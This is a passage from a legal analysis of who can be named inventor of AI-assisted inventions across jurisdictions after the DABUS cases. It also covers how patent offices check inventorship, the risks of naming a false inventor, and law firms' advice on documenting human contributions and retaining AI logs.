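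Thaler also made a fallback request, in which he named no inventor and claimed the right to the patent as DABUS's owner. The Board agreed that the duty to name an inventor arguably does not apply if no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still explain where the right to the patent came from, and DABUS had no right to transfer. The Board accepted that some inventions could therefore be patentable in principle with nobody entitled to the patent, and it left that problem to lawmakers. It also said it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor, and Thaler later based a new case on this remark.

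### Results in other countries

South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 naming DABUS as the inventor, and it still stands. Its patent office checks formalities, including inventorship, but does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive. The grant is weak evidence of how a South African court would rule if someone contested the patent.

According to The Artificial Inventor Project, an Australian judge held a week later that an AI system could be an inventor and that its owner had the best claim to the patent. A larger panel of the same court reversed his decision in April 2022, and the High Court declined to hear an appeal. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected Thaler's case on January 30, 2025, and the country's Supreme Court has also ruled against him. India's patent office refused the application on April 15, 2026, and Thaler has appealed.

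In March 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project listed further appeals as pending in Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea, and refusals as final in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. It also notes that Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor. The offices and courts that refused the applications agree that a machine cannot be the inventor, but they can still differ widely on what a person must do to qualify as one.

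### When Thaler named himself

After Thaler lost in London, his lawyer Ryan Abbott predicted that future disputes would concern "how much and what kinds of contributions" a person has to make, Law360 reported in *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules*. Thaler's own cases soon raised this question, because he then asked several offices and courts to accept him as the inventor. His account of what DABUS had done stayed the same, so the results allow an unusually direct comparison between countries.

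Germany's highest civil court ruled in June 2024 that an applicant can and must name a person as the inventor even if an AI system found the technical solution (BGH 2024, X ZB 5/22). The court rejected a version of the application that named Thaler but asked to add to the description that an AI system had created the invention. It accepted a version that named him as the inventor and added that he had induced DABUS to generate the invention. The court said the words about DABUS made no legal difference because the form already made clear who the inventor was.

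The court also reasoned that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, and that its type or intensity is not decisive. The person can be the inventor even if the AI system made the main contribution. Finnegan explains that the human contribution need not be inventive in itself. The court excluded only contributions that did not influence the overall success and those made on the instructions of an inventor or a third party.

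This approach assumes that, at the current state of science, no system looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence" (quoted in Foley's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*). If so, there is always at least one person to name as inventor. The premise is hard to dispute, since someone has to build a system and turn it on, but for the same reason it does little to distinguish one project from another. People had prepared both GPT-5.4 and Maria, for example, even when those systems chose their own research area.

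**Switzerland, June 2025.** To be an inventor, a person must contribute to the AI process and also recognise that there is an invention, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's press release *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). In judgment B-2532/2024, the court found that Thaler met both conditions because he had at least helped to provide data and train DABUS, accepted the finished solutions, and recognised that they were eligible for protection. The Swiss patent office did not appeal.

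This is a little odd, because Thaler had told other offices that DABUS recognised the inventions. The court seems to have thought that a person can recognise an invention by accepting it as one, even if the machine noticed it first. If so, the second requirement is not very demanding, though someone must still look at the result.

**United Kingdom, September 2025.** Two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new form naming himself as inventor in a later application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The High Court of Justice upheld the patent office's refusal in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025).

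Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge, explained that the office does not investigate plausible statements of inventorship but may reject one that is "obviously defective". He gave the example of an applicant who names himself and Dr X as inventors, then writes that Dr X devised the invention and that he is only Dr X's employer. The office can see the mistake without investigating. Thaler's form had the same kind of defect, because he stated that DABUS had devised the invention.

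Thaler argued that he could reasonably believe he was the inventor because nobody knew what the law required. He suggested it might be enough to have trained or designed the system, caused it to generate the invention, owned it, or been the first person to appreciate its output. The judge declined to decide whether any of these was enough. He found the German, Swiss and US materials interesting but noted that they came from different legal systems. Thaler also lost on a separate point about deadlines, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear the case. British law therefore still doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to be the inventor when using AI.

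### The European Patent Office and "causal contribution"

Thaler returned to the EPO, relying mainly on the Board's earlier remark. He argued that he owned, trained and used DABUS, and that no case law prevented such a person from naming himself as the inventor. In *T 0528/25*, decided on February 5, 2026, the EPO Boards of Appeal accepted the general point but dismissed his appeal.

The Board reasoned that the Convention requires the inventor to be a person with legal capacity, but that its rules on patentability do not exclude AI-generated inventions. Such inventions could not be patented if no person could count as their inventor. The Board also reasoned that developing an invention with an AI system takes "some human input or influence", so it is possible in principle to identify someone who made a "causal contribution" to the invention, and that person can be regarded as its inventor.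 It noted that this fitted the German and Swiss rulings.

The argument shows why a broad meaning of "inventor" would be convenient, but it is weaker evidence that the Convention supports one. In J 8/20, the Board considered much the same gap between what is patentable and who may patent it, and said any solution was up to lawmakers. In 2026, a different Board treated the gap as a reason to let more people count as inventors.

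Thaler lost because the EPO must be able to tell whom an applicant is naming, even though it does not verify that the name is right. He submitted five versions:

- The first named him on the form, but the attached statement said that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor under traditional criteria. The Board found this contradictory.
- In the second and third he said that he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. He still credited DABUS with identifying its novelty, which the Board called "the core work of an inventor".
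- The fourth used the German sentence that the BGH had accepted. But Thaler put it on an EPO form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor, whereas the German form had also stated that the applicant was the inventor.
- The last gave only his name. The Board allowed that this might have solved the problem, but he filed it less than a month before the hearing. The examiners had earlier invited him twice to submit a new version, and he had declined.

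The Board also said it was not deciding what kind of human contribution is sufficient, so its comments on causal contribution show which way it leans but do not settle the threshold. The phrase about an inventor's core work somewhat supports the opposite view. If recognising the invention is central to being an inventor, someone who wrote a prompt and never read the answer has a weak claim. A future Board could use that phrase to adopt something like the Swiss test.

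### How the causal contribution standard works

Under the causal contribution standard, a person can be the inventor if their input influenced or prompted the result. They can meet this standard before the invention exists and without ever forming an idea of what it will be. The American conception test, by contrast, requires someone to have a complete idea of the invention in mind.

The clearest example of the difference is setting a problem, which is not enough for inventorship in the United States. Malte Köllner told JUVE Patent that in Germany, someone who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be named as the inventor if the system solves it. The AZT inventors had to know their drug's structure and how to make it, but someone who only asked a machine for an AIDS drug might qualify under the German test.

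The rulings do not settle how far back along the chain of causes a court would go. The Swiss court counted Thaler's part in training DABUS, even though that training was only general. Read broadly, this could make inventors of the engineers who trained Gemini 4, since without them there would have been no new reaction. A court would probably want a closer connection to the particular invention, and could use the German requirement of a significant influence to insist on one.

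No court has decided a case like Elena's. If she works alone and not on anyone's instructions, the four versions of her role would probably come out like this:

- **Only presses start:** she has a possible claim in Germany if starting the run counts as a significant influence, and a stronger one if she also prepared the system. If she pressed the button because her manager told her to, the manager is the better candidate.
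- **Sets the target and constraints:** she is probably the inventor in Germany, and also in Switzerland once she recognises the result as an invention.
- **Chooses one candidate:** she is probably an inventor in Germany if the choice mattered to the success. In Switzerland she would also need to have contributed to the AI process, for example by supplying data.
- **Modifies the output:** she is very likely an inventor of the modified enzyme. If she also set the system's task, she can probably claim the original too, which the American test might not allow.

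Countries' thresholds for inventorship differ most clearly in how they apply to a person who gives an AI system a problem and leaves it to find the solution.

| Where | What makes a person an inventor | Is giving an AI system the problem enough? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conceiving the complete invention, or contributing significantly to a joint one | Not by itself |
| United Kingdom | Devising the invention by coming up with its inventive concept | Undecided, but doubtful |
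| Germany | Significantly influencing the overall success | Probably |
| Switzerland | Contributing to the AI process and recognising the invention | Probably, if the person also recognises the result |
| European Patent Office | A causal contribution, in principle | Undecided, but possible |

### What the lower threshold asks of people

Where prompting or training an AI is enough to make someone an inventor, that person need not think much about the result. Elena could specify the plastic and the temperature, take no further part, and still have a good claim under German law to an enzyme she has never looked at. She would not have to understand its sequence, compare it with the other candidates or know the test results. The Swiss test would require her to look at the enzyme, but she could do so after the laboratory had finished its experiments.

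In Germany, a company can patent an AI-generated invention in the name of whoever set the problem. It may still want chemists there to catch mistakes or improve the product, but the inventor rule gives it little extra reason to pay for them. This removes most of the pressure that the hopeful view of the rule depends on.

The difference probably matters less for companies that sell worldwide. A drug company that wants patents in both Germany and the United States has to satisfy the American test to get the American patent. Running the research twice would make little sense, so the company would presumably plan the project around the stricter American rule. The lower threshold should matter more to companies that need protection only in Europe, or that care less about losing the American patent.

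The causal standard makes it easier for applicants to be honest about AI's role. A German applicant can name the person who set the problem and say that this person induced an AI system to produce the solution. Under the conception test, the same applicant would have to show that someone had the whole idea in mind, which gives the applicant a reason to exaggerate what that person did.

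## Who checks the named inventor, and what a false name costs

Patent offices rarely check whether an applicant has exaggerated what the named inventor did. Suppose Elena only pressed start, but her company names her as the inventor of the enzyme on a US application. A patent examiner will compare the enzyme with earlier ones and ask whether a skilled person would have found it obvious, but will almost certainly not ask what Elena did. The first person to ask is likely to be a competitor's lawyer, years later, after the company has sued somebody for copying the enzyme.

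### What the patent offices check

The company names Elena as the inventor on its application, and she signs an inventor's declaration. The USPTO then presumes she is the actual inventor. In its 2025 guidance, the USPTO tells examiners to reject all claims in any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but it does not tell them to look for AI systems that applicants have left out.

The same guidance lets some applicants solve the problem by removing the AI system from the list of inventors. Companies often file in another country first and then claim that earlier filing date in the United States. If the foreign application named a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the US application must list only the person. If the foreign application named only the AI system, the office will not accept the earlier date. Nothing in this procedure prompts an examiner to ask whether the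 remaining person conceived the whole invention.

Under *Rule 19* of the European Patent Office's rules, as published on the legal website IPPT, the office "shall not verify the accuracy of the designation of the inventor". According to Shchetynin and colleagues, it looks for formal faults, such as a missing name, country of residence or signature.

The clearest account of British practice comes from the UK Supreme Court hearing of Thaler's first case, in an exchange that the High Court of Justice later quoted. Lord Kitchin asked Stuart Baran, the patent office's barrister, whether the office could have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. Baran answered that "nothing" would have happened. The office would not ask whether the inventor was Thaler or one of his colleagues, or even check whether the person existed. "We don't check the electoral roll," he said. The office has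 no power to make these checks, and it treats inventions made entirely by people in the same way.

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley defended light checking by patent examiners. He argued that few patents ever matter commercially, so it is cheaper to leave close scrutiny to the courts, which review only disputed patents. This seems sensible for inventorship, since an examiner can hardly interview everyone in a laboratory. But it works only if somebody has a reason to contest the named inventor and a way to find out that the name is false.

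### Why the candid applicant loses

Thaler's later applications failed because of what he told the offices. He named himself on the form but credited DABUS in an attached statement. He argued to the examiners at the EPO (2024) that an office with no duty to verify the name should check only that the form named a human being. The examiners replied that they had to read the application as a whole.

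Thaler's lawyers explained the contradiction by saying that the form gave the legal assessment of his professional representative, while the attached statement gave the view of Thaler, who was not a lawyer. The EPO answered that a representative is responsible for everything filed on a client's behalf. Thaler also mentioned his duty of candour, the duty to be honest with the US patent office. The examiners said that his duties to other authorities made no difference to a European application.

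Thaler complained to the High Court of Justice in London that he was worse off for being transparent. He argued that an applicant who had named himself and said nothing about AI would have faced no objection. The judge wrote that this was "no doubt correct". He suggested that a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said this was not a matter for him.

This is because the offices can compare an applicant's documents with one another and with the law, but not with what happened in the laboratory. Any evidence against the named inventor therefore has to come from the applicant.

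An application can mention AI and still succeed, despite Thaler's experience. If Elena's company wrote that an AI system designed the enzyme and that she replaced two amino acids to stop it clumping, the application would not contradict itself. A cautious lawyer may still advise saying as little as possible about the AI's role, because an opponent could later quote any detail. The offices' checks therefore reveal little about how much of an invention came from AI, and applicants have a reason not to disclose it.

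### What Elena risks by signing

Falsely naming an inventor is riskier in the United States than this light checking suggests, because US law penalizes wilful false statements by applicants. In the inventor's declaration, Elena must state that she believes she is the original inventor, or an original joint inventor, of what the application claims. Section 115 of the patent statute also requires her to acknowledge that a wilful false statement can bring a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

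This is a serious threat in law, both to her and to anyone who knowingly helps her lie. But her declaration states only what she believes. If she has studied the winning sequence, and a lawyer has told her that an AI system is a tool whose ideas belong to its user, she may honestly believe that she invented the enzyme. The law is unsettled enough to make that belief reasonable. A prosecutor would have to learn of the case and then prove that she knew her declaration was false. The threat is more credible if she never looked at the enzyme and signed because her manager told her to.

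The company also has to worry about inequitable conduct, which means deceiving the patent office to get a patent. Inventors, their lawyers and others substantially involved in an application must disclose what they know to be material to patentability. The USPTO's 2024 guidance gave the example of evidence that an AI system had made the contribution credited to a named inventor. The 2025 guidance dropped the example, but the duty remains.

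Inequitable conduct is hard to prove. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit held that a challenger must normally show that the patent office would have refused the claim if it had known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. An intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence. The court made an exception to the first requirement for egregious misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false sworn statement.

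If a challenger does succeed, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, including claims that have nothing wrong with them, and related patents may become unenforceable too. In *PerSeptive Biosystems v. Pharmacia* (2000), the Federal Circuit upheld this sanction against an owner who misrepresented who the inventors were, although the court later made the test stricter. The law firm Duane Morris warns in *Patents Demise Inventor Gone Without a Trace* (2026) that courts can hold patents that omit an inventor both invalid and unenforceable. These are separate risks, because a patent can be invalid even if everyone involved acted honestly.

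### Fortress Iron and the missing co-inventor

The Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026) involved two patents on a vertical cable railing that customers could buy as a pre-assembled panel. Matthew Sherstad, the owner of Fortress Iron, had the idea in March 2013, and an employee, Kevin Burt, sketched a design. They built a prototype with the help of a Chinese quality-control company, but the cables rotated when anyone tightened them. Two of the Chinese company's employees, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes to fix this, and Fortress used their changes in the final design. The patents Fortress obtained named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors.

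Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in January 2021 for infringing the patents. During the lawsuit Digger learned what Huang and Lin had done, and Fortress accepted that both were co-inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him, but could not find Huang, who had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details.

US patents usually survive this kind of mistake. Under Section 256 of the patent statute, omitting an inventor, or naming someone who is not one, does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct the error. The patent office can correct it if everyone involved applies. Otherwise, a court can order the correction after notice and a hearing for "all parties concerned". Fortress asked the court to add Huang without notice, arguing that he could only benefit from being named on the patent.

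On April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit held that inventorship could not be corrected without notice to Huang, because an omitted co-inventor is a party concerned and nobody could be sure whether he would benefit. Without the correction, both patents were invalid. Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor was enough, since under the statute "whoever invents" something may obtain a patent. The judges rejected this argument because "whoever" does not mean "less than all".

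After the ruling, Fortress looked for Huang again and found him. Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which asked the same judges or the full court to rehear the case, reported that the company had applied to the patent office to add him. The office had not granted the request by May 4. The petition also warned that every co-inventor now held a "kill switch", because one who moved to a competitor could destroy the patent by objecting to being named on it. This is the losing party's worst-case account. The case concerned a man nobody could find, and the judges did not say what they would do if an undisputed inventor appeared and objected. Fed Circuit Blog's *Recent En Banc Activity* (2026) reported in June that the court had denied the petition.

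Even a successful correction can come too late. Law360's *Fed. Circ. In March IPR And The Limits Of Retroactivity* (2026) describes how Implicit got the patent office to correct the inventors on its patents in August 2022, during a long dispute with Sonos. The corrections applied retroactively, but the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Implicit had forfeited its chance to use them in a new argument that its inventions predated the work Sonos relied on.

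Neither case involved AI. *Fortress Iron* is relevant because the patent office missed a real contribution, which came to light in a lawsuit about something else, and the company lost both patents as a result. Huang and Lin had found a way to fix a fault in somebody else's design, as Marisa and Naz did in the USPTO's cancer-drug example. In an automated laboratory, an AI system might well make that kind of contribution.

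### Can an AI's contribution leave an error that no one can correct?

Huang could have been added to the patents as an inventor if Fortress had found him in time, but an AI system can never be added. Goldstein and Holman argue from this difference that many patents on AI-assisted inventions may be impossible to save.

Goldstein and Holman give the example of a new use for an old drug. Researchers had identified a protein, TNF, as a possible target for treating a rare illness, idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease. Meanwhile, an AI system that assessed how likely approved drugs were to work against different diseases ranked adalimumab first for this one. A patient whom other treatments had not helped then took adalimumab and went into long-term remission. Goldstein and Holman ask whether a human colleague who had picked out adalimumab would have been a co-inventor. They don't claim to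 know who legally invented this treatment, but they think the machine's part in such cases can be too important to ignore.

*Fortress Iron* strengthens their argument that a person's conception is incomplete when an AI system supplied a significant part of the idea. If they are right, the patent's list of inventors is wrong and nobody can correct it, so the patent is invalid under *Fortress Iron*. They propose that Congress let owners file without naming inventors.

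The best reply is that, under the statute, only a human can be an omitted inventor. Section 256 concerns the error of "omitting inventors", and in *Fortress Iron* the Federal Circuit relied on the statute's definition of joint inventors as "individuals", a word that covers only human beings. On this reading, leaving an AI system off the list of inventors is not an omission, however much it contributed. The USPTO takes a similar view.

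This reply seems right, but it does not save a patent that has no human inventor. Section 256 also covers the error of naming someone who is not an inventor. If a court finds that Elena conceived nothing, the correction would be to remove her name, which would leave the patent without the inventor the statute requires. Her company would lose the patent even though leaving the AI system off it was not an error.

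The disagreement therefore matters most when a person and a machine each supplied part of the idea, as when Elena changes two amino acids in the AI system's sequence. A challenger would do better to argue that her conception was incomplete than to call the machine an omitted inventor, because the statute's definition of an inventor is settled, while the question of conception is still open. Until a court decides that question, companies have some reason to make sure a person's contribution is large.

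### Who could expose a false name

A person whom a company leaves off a patent often has a financial reason to object. Unless they have agreed otherwise, each co-inventor presumptively owns a share of the whole patent and can use the invention without the others' permission, as the Federal Circuit noted in *Fortress Iron*. Falana, the chemist in the liquid-crystal case, got onto the patent by suing. An AI system has no such interest and cannot sue. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that applicants instead risk a competitor noticing the discrepancy and getting a court to invalidate the patent.

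A competitor will usually investigate inventorship only after the patent owner has sued or threatened to sue it. In an American lawsuit, it can then demand internal documents and question Elena under oath. Good evidence may be easier to find than in an ordinary inventorship dispute, because an AI system may have kept a log of what it proposed and when, while people seldom keep such records of their conversations. But the competitor must bring this challenge in court, because inter partes review, a cheaper procedure in which the patent office reconsiders patents it has granted, allows challenges based only on earlier patents and publications.

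US courts also presume that a patent is valid, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. This requires more than showing that something is probably true, but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The competitor would have to show that Elena did not conceive the enzyme, while she could testify that she had worked out the important part before the run began. Logs would help the competitor if they contained her instructions and those instructions included nothing about the solution, unless a court decided that reading and understanding the machine's answer is enough to count as conception.

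A rival drug company that uses AI heavily might hesitate to make this argument, because winning could set a precedent that threatens its own patents. Makers of generic drugs have less to lose, so they are probably the most likely to try it.

In Britain, even a competitor with good evidence that the named inventor is false may be unable to use it to revoke the patent. The Patents Act lets only someone whom a court or the patent office has found entitled to a patent apply to revoke it on the ground that the wrong person received it. German law similarly reserves this challenge for the person whose invention somebody took. These rules make sense in a dispute between two people, but if a machine made the invention and no human has a right to it, there may be nobody who can bring the challenge. A competitor could still attack the patent on other grounds, such as obviousness, but a false name would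 do the owner little harm.

### The expected loss for a minor device and a major drug

A company deciding how much to worry about a false name on a US patent could use a simple formula:

Expected loss = chance of litigation × chance that inventorship is raised × chance that it is proved × value of the patent

The formula assumes that the name is false. Published figures give a rough estimate of the first term. *Probabilistic Patents* (Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro, 2005) reports that only about 1.5% of patents are litigated and only 0.1% go to trial. Drug patents are challenged far more often. *Recent Trends in Brand-Name and Generic Drug Competition* (Henry Grabowski, Genia Long and Richard Mortimer, 2014) found that generic companies had challenged patents on more than 80% of the new drugs that first faced generic competition in 2011 and 2012. Such challenges usually lead to lawsuits.

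No comparable rates exist for challenges to an AI system's role, so the other numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The table assumes that lawyers in a drug case, where much more money is at stake, are three times as likely to investigate inventorship.

| | Minor device | Major drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of litigation | 1.5% (published average) | 80% (based on published challenges) |
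| Chance that inventorship is raised | 10% (illustrative) | 30% (illustrative) |
| Chance that it is proved | 20% (illustrative) | 20% (illustrative) |
| Value of the patent | $500,000 (illustrative) | $5 billion (illustrative) |
| Expected loss | $150 | $240 million |

On these assumptions, a false name gives the device maker a 0.03% chance of losing its patent and the drug company a 4.8% chance. The exact amounts mean little. If drug companies' opponents raised inventorship only 10% of the time, for example, the expected loss would fall to $80 million. The 80% figure also describes drugs that attracted generic competitors, and a drug often has several patents, so the chance for any one patent could be much lower. But the gap between the two cases is so large that it would remain after almost any reasonable change to the numbers.

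The formula leaves out some costs, including lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and the loss of related patents to a finding of inequitable conduct. It also leaves out settlements. A company that knows its choice of named inventor could be challenged may accept a worse deal to avoid a trial, so a false name can cost it money even if nobody proves the name is false.

An expected loss of $240 million would not, by itself, make lying unprofitable. A drug company that named a false inventor would still expect to keep about 95% of the patent's value, whereas with no inventor it would have no patent. If those were the only choices, a company that cared only about money would lie in both cases.

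A company can usually choose a third option: having someone make a real contribution while the invention is still incomplete. A purely self-interested company would pay at most roughly the expected loss for this. For the drug, $240 million would easily cover a team of chemists who followed the research from the start and changed its direction. For the device, $150 might buy an hour or two of an engineer's time. The threat of losing a patent could therefore encourage serious human involvement in the most valuable projects but have almost no effect on the rest. The valuable projects are not necessarily the ones that most need supervision, since an experiment can be dangerous without producing anything worth patenting.

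## How companies respond: records, required iterations and secrecy

Patent lawyers mostly advise companies to make sure a person contributes to each invention and to keep records that prove it. The American law firm Sterne Kessler published an unusually detailed scheme for this in *Corporate Counsel* in June 2026. The firm starts from a case much like the one in which Elena only presses start, and warns that the result may have no inventor.

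The firm's remedy is to design research so that human conception is "real, identifiable, and documented". Scientists write a conception report before they use AI and a work report while they use it. They attach both to an invention disclosure form, the internal document they use to ask the company's lawyers to seek a patent. Companies may also require a minimum number of rounds with the AI system before a scientist can submit the form. Any of these steps could make scientists think harder about their work, but they could also complete them without much thought.

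### The conception report

In the conception report, the scientist describes the product she wants, the closest existing product and the improvement she expects. She also states the specific problem the AI system should solve, the limits she has set for it, and why she thinks those limits will help. Elena would write that she wants an enzyme that works at 80 °C, identify the nearest natural enzyme, and explain which of its regions the system must not change.

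This takes some thought, and it happens early enough to affect the research. It could also help Elena notice mistakes. If she predicted a twofold improvement and the laboratory reports a twentyfold one, she has a reason to check the measurement. But the report does not cover hazards or what would make her stop a run.

The conception report is weaker legal evidence than its name suggests. Before the system runs, Elena may have only a goal and some constraints, and the law firm Knobbe Martens cautions that a general research goal or a prompt may not be enough for conception. An honest report could help someone challenging the patent by showing that she did not yet know the enzyme's sequence. The report would help her most if she already had a workable idea of her own. In Germany, the same document would be much stronger evidence because it shows how she set the system's task.

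Sterne Kessler also wants scientists to document their part in a way that "supports a human inventorship narrative". Scientists who write with that aim will probably describe their role generously. King warns that organisations may credit employees with broad inventive contributions in order to patent discoveries that machines largely made.

### The work report and the minimum number of iterations

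The work report records the research as it happens. Sterne Kessler suggests including details such as how many results the system returned, how many iterations it needed, and how the scientist chose the final result. Notes made at the time are harder to embellish than memories, and a scientist who has to write down her choice while the alternatives are still on the screen may compare them more carefully.

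The firm then proposes barring scientists from requesting a patent until they have completed a set number of AI iterations, "whether five, 10, or more". It says the purpose is to make them engage with the problem and to show that they refined the inputs, evaluated the outputs and used their own judgment.

A scientist can easily reach the required number of iterations without doing any of that. Elena could ask for another sequence nine times, barely read the answers, and go back to the first. In a self-running laboratory, it is unclear what counts as an iteration, since the system may complete hundreds of rounds before anyone looks. The number also has little legal significance, since a chemist who spots and fixes a flaw in the first output has a better claim to inventorship than one who accepts the tenth.

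More rounds can also mislead scientists. Suppose the system proposes ten equally good enzymes, and each measurement of their activity includes some random error. The enzyme with the highest score probably had the most favourable error, so a scientist who picks it will tend to overestimate its activity. Testing that enzyme again would correct this, but a rule that sets a minimum number of iterations does not require a second test.

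The minimum also comes at the wrong point for preventing harm. In Baum and Laux's terms, it is a gate in front of the patent department, so a scientist who has not reached it cannot request a patent, but the laboratory's robots can continue running experiments.

A company could make the minimum more useful by counting only the rounds in which a scientist changed something and wrote down why. That would fit Sterne Kessler's stated purpose better than counting every round.

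### The invention disclosure form

On the disclosure form, scientists explain how many iterations they performed and why. They also answer questions in their own words:

- Which AI-generated result do they want to protect, which others did they drop, and why?
- Which tests did they perform, and why those instead of others?
- Which further tests do they plan for the next 12 months, and what do they expect to learn?

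These questions are harder to answer by bluffing. Elena cannot say much about why she dropped a candidate without knowing something about it, and a colleague in the same field could ask her for more detail. If she ran no tests, she must either admit it or lie. Her forecast for the next year may be the most useful answer, because later experiments can prove it wrong.

The form's weakness is that she fills it in after choosing. People can easily invent good reasons for a choice they made casually, and as the AZT case showed, an inventor's reasons do not count towards conception anyway. Sterne Kessler notes that scientists can complete much of the form from the two earlier reports, which saves time but means the form may contain little new thinking.

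The scheme would work much better if someone read the answers and sent weak ones back. Sterne Kessler recommends regular training for scientists but not a reviewer of this kind. Morgan Lewis comes closer, recommending structured interviews of inventors and internal audits of inventorship decisions. It also tells companies to prohibit patent filings for inventions that AI conceived, which would sometimes require a company to tell its own scientists that they had not invented anything.

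### Advice that could change the research

Some lawyers want companies to reorganise the research as well as document it. Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* describes a medicinal chemist and an AI system working on the same drug. If the patent claims only the specific compound with a modified side chain, the chemist may have contributed enough to count as an inventor. The case for inventorship is much weaker if the patent claims the broader family of compounds that the AI system identified, or a mechanism that the system discovered and the chemist did not confirm by experiment. The firm tells in-house lawyers at drug and biotech companies to structure AI-assisted discovery around decisions that human scientists make.

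This advice partly supports the hopeful reading of the inventor rule. Broad claims are usually worth more than narrow ones, so a company that wants them has a reason to involve its chemists in more than the last adjustment. Some of that work would be experimental checking.

Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* goes further and recommends human review "at all critical steps". But a patent lawyer and a safety officer would probably consider different steps critical. The lawyer cares about when someone selects or changes the compound, while the safety officer cares more about the moment before the robots mix two reagents that could explode.

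There seem to be no published figures on how often companies document human contributions to AI-assisted inventions or how many have reorganised their research, so the available evidence is anecdotal. In March 2026, Innovation Research Interchange polled research managers on behalf of a member who was still "looking for ways to document and track" what AI systems contribute (*How do you document AI interactions during the inventive process?*, 2026). Quinn (2026), in *When AI Adoption Outpaces IP Protection*, writes that many companies are adopting AI faster than their governance and intellectual property reviews can accommodate. If these impressions are right, companies are well behind the lawyers' advice.

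### The logging dilemma

Sterne Kessler prefers a blanket policy that "keeps some data, but perhaps not all" to keeping every prompt. A full log could corroborate the scientist's account, as a laboratory notebook would. But a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the patent names the wrong inventor, and a detailed log might provide it. The firm admits that a plan without the accompanying prompts could look bad.

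Suppose Elena says she worked out which two amino acids to replace. If the log records her typing in both replacements, it is excellent evidence for her. If it records that she asked the system to stop the clumping and the system chose the replacements, the company could lose its patent. Without the log, the challenger might have little evidence except her own testimony.

A company therefore benefits from keeping full logs if its scientists really invent, and from keeping sparse ones if they do not. A court might be suspicious of missing records, but the company can explain that it adopted a blanket policy of keeping few records before anyone knew what the logs would contain.

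*AI-assisted inventions*, guidance from another law firm, McDonald Hopkins, instead advises companies to keep detailed records. The firm accepts that missing records "might seem advantageous" because they make AI's role harder to prove. But it expects opponents to recover prompts and session histories with digital forensics, and the company would then have no record of its own to show what its scientist added. It recommends tamper-evident logs and contracts that require AI vendors to keep session data for the life of the patent, up to 20 years from filing, and for any later period in which someone could still challenge it.

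The law also requires a company to preserve relevant evidence, including AI records, once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* points out that this duty can begin well before anyone files a complaint. Many AI tools delete conversations automatically, so a company can breach the duty by doing nothing. National Law Review adds that employees should not edit such records or copy them selectively in ways that change the context. These duties cover only records that still exist when the company begins to expect a lawsuit, not prompts it routinely deleted years earlier.

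Sending the records through the legal department may not keep them private either. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* describes an October 2025 ruling, in a copyright case against OpenAI, on a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts. The company's lawyers had supposedly asked for the spreadsheet, but the court held that attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, did not cover it because it contained no legal advice.

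AI vendors may also hold copies of users' conversations. According to Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users thought they had deleted, and a judge later upheld an order to produce about 20 million of them without identifying details. Nobody could tell from anonymous logs what Elena typed, but a court in a patent case could order the vendor to produce more specific records.

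### What an auditor would find

An auditor checking the research for safety or reliability needs more records than a patent lawyer does. If a laboratory produces a toxic gas or a result that nobody can repeat, an investigator will want the failed runs, the rejected candidates, the exact instructions and the times when people intervened. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), an analysis of how markets for AI-driven research might work, proposes storing AI scientists' full reasoning traces, data and code, at least temporarily, so that auditors can find fraud or incompetence. Under Sterne Kessler's proposal, the company might keep only the number of iterations and an explanation of why the winning candidate was chosen.

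Patent law could therefore make the research harder to audit. A cautious lawyer most wants to get rid of logs from projects in which people did little, but an auditor has the most reason to examine those projects. A company could keep a separate log for safety, but an opponent in a patent case could request that too. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?* advises corporate lawyers to write prompt-retention policies "to manage litigation risk", which is a sensible aim for a lawyer but doesn't cover what an auditor needs.

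McDonald Hopkins' approach would serve an auditor far better, even though the firm recommends it only to protect patents. Investors could also push companies toward it. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that uncertainty over who invented something should lower the price of an AI-assisted invention. If buyers come to agree, they will presumably pay more for a patent with good records, which would give companies a reason to keep such records even if nobody sues. But a buyer checking whether a patent is valid may not care about the failed runs.

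### When AI also writes the application

In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that AI is rapidly improving at writing patent applications and that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer the AI-drafted versions. Baker Donelson's *Privilege, Discovery, and Litigation Risks in Enforcing AI-Drafted Patents* reports that inventors have also started using AI to draft applications, including descriptions of the invention and drawings.

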